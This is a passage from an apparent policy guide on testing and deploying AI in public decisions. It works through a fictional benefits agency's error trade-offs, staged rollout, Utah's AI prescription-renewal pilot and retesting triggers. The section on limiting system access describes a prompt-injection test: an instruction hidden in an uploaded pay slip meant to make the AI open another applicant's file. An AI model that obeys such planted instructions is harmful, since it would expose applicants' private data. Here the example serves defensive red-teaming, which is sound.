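In both storm forecasting and breast screening, people eventually learn the right answer independently of what the AI or the staff thought. Radiologists don't know at the time which cancers they have missed, but researchers can count many of them by following every woman until her next screening. Forecasters and screening programs also handle large numbers of similar cases, and had measured their performance for years before AI arrived. The tests in both fields included the people who would use the AI.

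The benefits agency falls in between. An application has a right answer under the rules, but the agency has to pay experts to find it. AI is much harder to evaluate on other public tasks, because the right answer is in dispute or nobody ever observes it.

An official deciding an asylum claim must judge whether the applicant would face persecution at home. Nobody finds out whether that judgment was right if the government grants asylum, and the government rarely tracks what happens to people it refuses and sends back. Child protection has the same problem, because when social workers take a child into care, nobody can observe what would have happened at home.

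Training or testing the AI on something that officials do record can be misleading. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores reports of possible abuse by predicting whether the child will end up in care, which depends partly on what the authorities do. If they remove children from poor families too readily, a tool that predicts removals perfectly will repeat the mistake and still look accurate.

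### What can stand in for a right answer

The most direct substitute is agreement between experts. Suppose two experienced officials independently decide the same 500 asylum files and agree on 380, or 76%. An AI that agrees with each of them about 76% of the time matches them as closely as they match each other. If it agreed only 60% of the time, the lower rate would need a good explanation. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy. If officials wrongly assume that truthful applicants always remember dates consistently, an AI that makes the same assumption will score better than a fairer one.

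Appeals are heard by a judge who took no part in the original decision, but only some cases are appealed. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 4,000 people appeal and 2,000 win. If the judges are right, at least 20% of the refusals were wrong. If everyone who didn't appeal had also been wrongly refused, the figure would be 80%. Applicants without a lawyer are less likely to appeal, so a fall in successful appeals after an agency adopts AI might mean better decisions or fewer applicants with lawyers. Appeals by applicants also don't identify people the agency wrongly accepted.

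Audits can cover every kind of decision. A senior official takes a random sample of approvals and refusals, without knowing which involved AI, and checks whether each decision-maker considered all the evidence, applied the current law and gave reasons that the file supports. An audit can't determine whether an applicant would have been in danger, but it can find faults that make a decision unsafe either way, such as an invented quotation or a ground of the claim that nobody addressed.

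Another organisation's records can sometimes help test a tool's predictions. Researchers compared the Allegheny scores with hospital records and found that children with high scores were much more likely to have been treated for injuries. This is better evidence than the scores' ability to predict removals, because the child protection agency didn't create the hospital records. It is still incomplete, since neglect often leaves no injury and most injuries to children are accidents.

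An agency can also look for a smaller task that has a right answer. In the Home Office pilot described earlier, specialists found that 9% of the AI's interview summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, although nobody could establish which asylum decisions were correct. The same approach works in child protection, where staff can check whether an AI found every earlier report about a family but not whether it was right to recommend removing the child.

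## Deciding, setting limits and judging again when the model changes

The invented benefits agency does have right answers to judge by, because its experts worked them out for 2,000 past applications. At the rates measured in that test, its caseworkers refuse 2,800 eligible households a year and approve 1,800 ineligible ones. The AI would refuse 1,750 eligible households and approve 2,700 ineligible ones. The total errors, 4,600 and 4,450, are so close that the verdict depends on how bad the agency considers each kind.

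### Weighing the two errors

Switching from caseworkers to the AI would prevent 1,050 wrongful refusals a year and add 900 wrongful approvals. If a wrongful approval counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as *w*, the AI does less harm when 1,050 × *w* is more than 900, which means *w* is above about 0.86. An agency that considers the two errors equally bad should slightly prefer the AI.

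No test can measure *w*. Suppose the average benefit is $300 a month, a wrongly refused household goes without it for two months before it reapplies successfully, and a wrongly approved household receives it for six months before its next review. In dollars alone, a wrong refusal costs the household $600 and a wrong approval costs the public $1,800, so *w* is 0.33 and the caseworkers are better. But $600 matters much more to a family that can't buy food than to the public budget. If the agency decides that a dollar lost by that family is as bad as three dollars misspent, *w* rises to 1 and the AI is better.

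The 0.86 is uncertain too, because it is based on only 2,000 files. The chance that the AI is really the better choice is roughly 60% if *w* is 1 and over 95% if *w* is 3.

The AI also failed a pass mark that the agency had written down before the test, which allowed wrongful approvals to rise by at most two percentage points. The weighted total can disagree with the pass marks because it lets a gain on one error make up for a loss on the other. The agency's margins, 350 households for refusals and 600 for approvals, suggest it counts a wrongful refusal about 1.7 times as heavily as a wrongful approval, and at that weight the AI would have the better total. Even so, the agency shouldn't waive the limit now that it has seen the result. If its managers think the limit was a mistake, they can publish a new rule with their reasons and test the AI against it on fresh files.

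### Giving the AI part of the decision

The agency could let the AI approve applications and have caseworkers decide the ones it doesn't approve. The AI would approve 68,250 eligible applicants and 2,700 ineligible ones, leaving 29,050 files for caseworkers. If caseworkers made errors at their usual rates, they would wrongly refuse 4% of the 1,750 eligible applicants in those files, or 70, and wrongly approve 6% of the 27,300 ineligible ones, or 1,638. Including the AI's 2,700, there would be 4,338 wrongful approvals.

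The estimate of 70 wrongful refusals is too low because it assumes that staff errors are independent of the AI's. In the test, caseworkers had also refused 15 of the 35 eligible applicants whom the AI refused, which is 43% rather than the assumed 4%. Some files are hard for both. Based on the overlap found in the test, the agency should expect 750 wrongful refusals and 3,700 wrongful approvals.

In practice, eligible applicants could fare worse than that. About 94% of the files reaching staff would come from ineligible people, compared with 30% today, and caseworkers who notice this may start refusing almost by habit. If they refused everyone, the result would be the same as letting the AI decide alone. The agency could reduce the risk by mixing in files that the AI would have approved, without marking which are which.

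Another division of the work looks better. Caseworkers decide every application as they do now, without seeing the AI's opinion, and the AI then reads only the refusals. Where it would have approved, a second, experienced caseworker decides the file again. The test suggests that this would happen 3,950 times a year, for 2,050 eligible applicants and 1,900 ineligible ones. The last row of this table assumes that the second caseworker is right 90% of the time:

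| Who decides | Decisions by staff | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 100,000 | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| AI alone | 0 | 1,750 | 2,700 |
| AI approves, staff decide the rest, if errors are independent | 29,050 | 70 | 4,338 |
| AI approves, staff decide the rest, with the overlap in the test | 29,050 | 750 | 3,700 |
| Staff decide, with a second look at refusals the AI would approve | 103,950 | 955 | 1,990 |

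The 90% accuracy assumed for the second caseworker is a guess, and it may be too high because these files are difficult. If the second caseworker were right only 70% of the time, there would be 1,365 wrongful refusals and 2,370 wrongful approvals. That is 1.9 points more wrongful approvals than now, so the agency could hardly be confident of staying within its two-point limit. It would have to measure the second caseworkers' accuracy before relying on them.

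The second look takes about 2,000 extra hours a year, while letting the AI approve would save about 35,000. An agency with a long backlog might be tempted by that saving, since slow decisions also leave people without food. But letting the AI approve would more than double wrongful approvals, far outside the limit. That would also have a weak legal basis in the United States because of the merit-staff rule for food assistance.

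### Who sets the weights and who bears the errors

The people who set *w* should be accountable to the public and should publish it before the test. Xavier makes senior officials responsible for defining how much risk an agency will accept. That is a reasonable minimum, but a benefits agency should also consult applicants, because the finance department will see every wrongful approval in its accounts but few of the wrongful refusals. Lawmakers may already have biased the choice, since the American rule that will charge states for high payment error rates gives no weight to wrongful refusals.

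A single weight for everyone can still hide harm to one group. The AI wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants with irregular income, compared with 20% for caseworkers, and 1.7% of other eligible applicants, compared with 2.2%. Its errors fall unequally, but both groups would be better off with it.

Suppose an extra sample showed that the AI wrongly refuses 8% of eligible people who apply in Spanish, compared with 4% for caseworkers. If 3,500 such people apply each year, 140 more of them would lose assistance, even though the agency's total number of wrongful refusals still fell. Equality law may forbid this, and even where it doesn't, these applicants would have good reason to object. The agency could send all Spanish applications to caseworkers, which would slow decisions, or set a limit in advance on how much worse any group may do.

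Some people think a person should make certain decisions no matter how accurate the AI is. This is disputed in Utah, where an AI system has been working on prescription renewals since January 2026. The American College of Physicians objects to AI approving renewals without a physician reviewing them and being accountable at the time, and points out that a refill request can be when somebody notices a patient's condition getting worse. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, argues that renewals often need individual judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed.

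Whether a physician would notice something the AI missed is a question of accuracy, and a trial could measure it by having physicians examine some of the patients whose renewals the AI approved. Accountability is a separate question. A family that loses its food assistance should be able to put its case to someone who can change their mind and answer for the result, even if the AI has a lower error rate.

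Requiring a person to decide can do serious harm, though. If the AI makes fewer mistakes, other families go without assistance because of the requirement, and a staff member who signs off in a hurry hasn't given the applicant a hearing. In the benefits example, accuracy and the right to a hearing conflict less than they seem to, because few people want a hearing about an approval. Staff could make every refusal, and any applicant could ask for a person to decide, while the agency kept most of the AI's advantages.

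### Limiting what the system can reach

An agency should also limit what the system is able to do, because instructions alone are a weak safeguard. A model can misinterpret an instruction, and a user can sometimes persuade it to ignore one. If the system's account can't send payments, the system can't send one even if it misunderstands its instructions.

For the second look at refusals, the AI needs access only to one application, its documents and the rulebook, not to other applicants' files, the internet or the payment system. It should be able to write only a flag and the reasons for it. Staff outside the project should control the log of the AI's actions so that the AI can't alter it. If a later version is allowed to approve applications, the payment software can refuse any amount above the legal maximum for the household's size.

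Xavier recommends several such layers, including role-based access, logging and deliberate attempts to break the system, because no single safeguard is enough. Each limit also needs a test. A tester should try to make the system open a neighbour's file, for example by hiding an instruction to do so in an uploaded pay slip.

### Releasing the system in stages

Even a system that has passed its test should start with a small share of cases. Suppose a later version meets both pass marks, and the agency wants to let it approve applications. After a shadow run, it could handle a random 5% of applications for three months, with a caseworker checking each approval before payment. It could then handle 25%, with checks on a sample, and finally all applications. Choosing the 5% at random lets the agency use the remaining 95% as a concurrent control group.

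At each stage the agency needs written stopping conditions that include numbers and name the person who must act. About 2.6% of the caseworkers' approvals are wrong (1,800 of 69,000). If experts check 200 of the AI's approvals each month, they should find about five errors if the AI is as good as staff. Pausing the AI whenever they find ten or more would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the AI's error rate doubled, there would be about a 60% chance of a pause in the first month and more than an 80% chance within two months.

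Some events should stop the system the first time they happen, such as payment to an invented household or access to a file outside the task. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers that automatically bring in stricter controls or suspension, which spares a manager from arguing for a halt while the project's supporters explain the problem away. The agency must also be able to carry on without the AI. It can't follow its own stopping rule if it has cut its staff because the AI handles 70% of the work.

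### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of particular state rules for a company while it tests a product. It did this for Doctronic, whose AI provides 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine's label, and the system checks a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not handle controlled drugs, change a dose or start a new treatment.

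The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the release into three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

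The company must report monthly, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But the agreement's benchmarks only list what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and don't set values the system has to reach. Utah set firmer conditions in its agreement with a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

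Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting acceptance by either physician, 97% of the recommendations were appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

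Neither the 91% nor the 97% would meet Legion's standard. The 97% is also less useful, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed with the AI, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed when it failed to ask a question it should have asked. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

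Some of the evidence is more reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The company rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor to moderate in risk at worst. Outside testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is the right comparison, but the slides don't include the figures.

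The phases are too small to reveal rare harm. If renewing a drug without a proper check seriously injured one patient in 2,000, there would be a better than even chance that none of the first 1,250 patients was injured. In the third phase, physicians would see only a small share of the decisions. The state would therefore need to track patients' hospital admissions as well as the agreement rate to find out whether automatic renewal is safe.

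The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In July the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

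Outside criticism led to tighter limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and similar drugs from the list. The office wanted patients on blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and to see a physician after about 90 days. It also told the company to drop a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. Clinical experts had reviewed the drug list before launch and flecainide was still on it, so the licensing board's comments were useful, and would have been more useful in January.

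The same memorandum contains a good argument for comparing the AI with current practice. Critics wanted the AI to renew a prescription only after obtaining the patient's full medical record or arranging a free video appointment. The office answered that many renewals already happen without such a record, such as when a pharmacist issues an emergency refill or a covering doctor works quickly through a queue. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut them out. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask those who decline why.

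Comparing the AI with real practice is fair, but the office admitted that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so its comparison relied on an estimate. It also conceded that recent test results matter most in long-term illness, which this pilot covers.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, which suggests that the state was not rushing. But the company told Fierce Healthcare that physicians would check 10% of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires them to review all of the next 1,000 patients. If the state has approved that change, it has weakened one of its most important safeguards. If it hasn't, the company's statement is wrong and somebody should correct it.

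In October Utah added three more health pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). This time the plan includes outside evaluators from the start (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### When a verdict expires

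A readiness verdict covers the system, rules and cases as they were during the test. Vendors replace models every few months. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the law professor Michelle Mello warns that once a client has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

The overall error rate can also change even when nobody changes the system. A tenth of the agency's eligible applicants have irregular incomes. If that share rose to a fifth because more people took casual work, the AI's wrongful refusals would rise from 1,750 to about 2,330 a year, even though its error rate on each type of case stayed the same.

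The agency should therefore write its triggers for retesting into the verdict:

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, instructions or settings | Rerun all the test files before the new version goes live |
| Lawmakers or officials change a rule | Update the answer key and rerun every case that the rule affects |
| The mix of applicants shifts | Recalculate the error rate for the new mix, and draw more cases of any type that has grown |
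| Successful appeals or errors found in checks exceed the limit | Pause the system and look for the cause |
| Staff start checking much faster, or many new staff join | Repeat the test with planted errors |
| Six months pass without any of these | Test on a new random sample |

Xavier suggests a review every quarter or half-year that must cover incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers and changes in what the system may do alone.

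Suppose an update decides 90 of the 2,000 files differently, correcting 50 old errors and making 40 new ones. It is slightly better overall, but the agency should read the 40 files with new errors before accepting it. If 30 of them concern people who are paid weekly, the update has probably broken something that used to work.

The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change, perhaps 30 days, and to keep the old version running until the agency has finished testing. Some vendors will refuse because they serve every customer from one model that they update continuously. For a high-stakes task, that is a good reason to choose another vendor. The agency should also add new files to its test set every year, since old ones gradually stop resembling current applications.

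### Choosing a date after "not ready"

If the verdict is "not ready", the agency has to decide when to look again, and published trends in AI capability can help a little. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

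A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 27 minutes. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Those figures are already old, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

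Neither horizon shows that a system is ready for work that requires 99% accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.5, raising the odds of success from 1 to 1 (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%) meant making the task 10.7 times shorter. If the same curve held up to odds of 99 to 1 (99%), the task would have to be about 2,600 times shorter than the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or roughly seven seconds long. That number isn't a serious estimate, because METR didn't design the curve to measure such high success rates, but it shows how little a horizon of several hours implies about near-perfect reliability. If both horizons had since grown tenfold, the same calculation would give just over a minute.

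Software tasks are also a poor stand-in for benefit claims. On the 2025 curve, a model would succeed on about 79% of tasks that take a person half an hour, but the invented agency's AI is right on 95.5% of applications, which take a caseworker about that long. Another system might do much worse than the curve if the rulebook is badly written or the documents are hard to read.

The trend in the AI's error rate on the agency's own cases is a better guide. Suppose the previous model wrongly approved 13.5% of ineligible applicants and the current one, released eight months later, wrongly approves 9%, a drop of one third. If that trend continues, the error rate would fall by another third in about eight months, to 6%, the same as the caseworkers' rate.

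Two data points are very weak evidence of a trend. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and even if AI improves faster in general, it might not improve on one type of case. The agency shouldn't just plan around August 2027. It could retest after four months, or sooner if the vendor releases a major new version.

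Testing too late could do more harm than testing too early, which wastes a few days of work. If a version were ready and prevented 1,050 wrongful refusals a year, each month of unnecessary delay would leave about 88 more eligible households without assistance.

The agency can use the wait to improve the test. With 600 ineligible applicants in the sample, a system exactly as accurate as the caseworkers would have only about a one-in-three chance of meeting the limit on wrongful approvals. With 2,400, its chance would be nearly nine in ten. Experts could gradually add such cases from the agency's routine quality checks, starting with the types of application that the AI got wrong most often and reporting those separately from the random sample.
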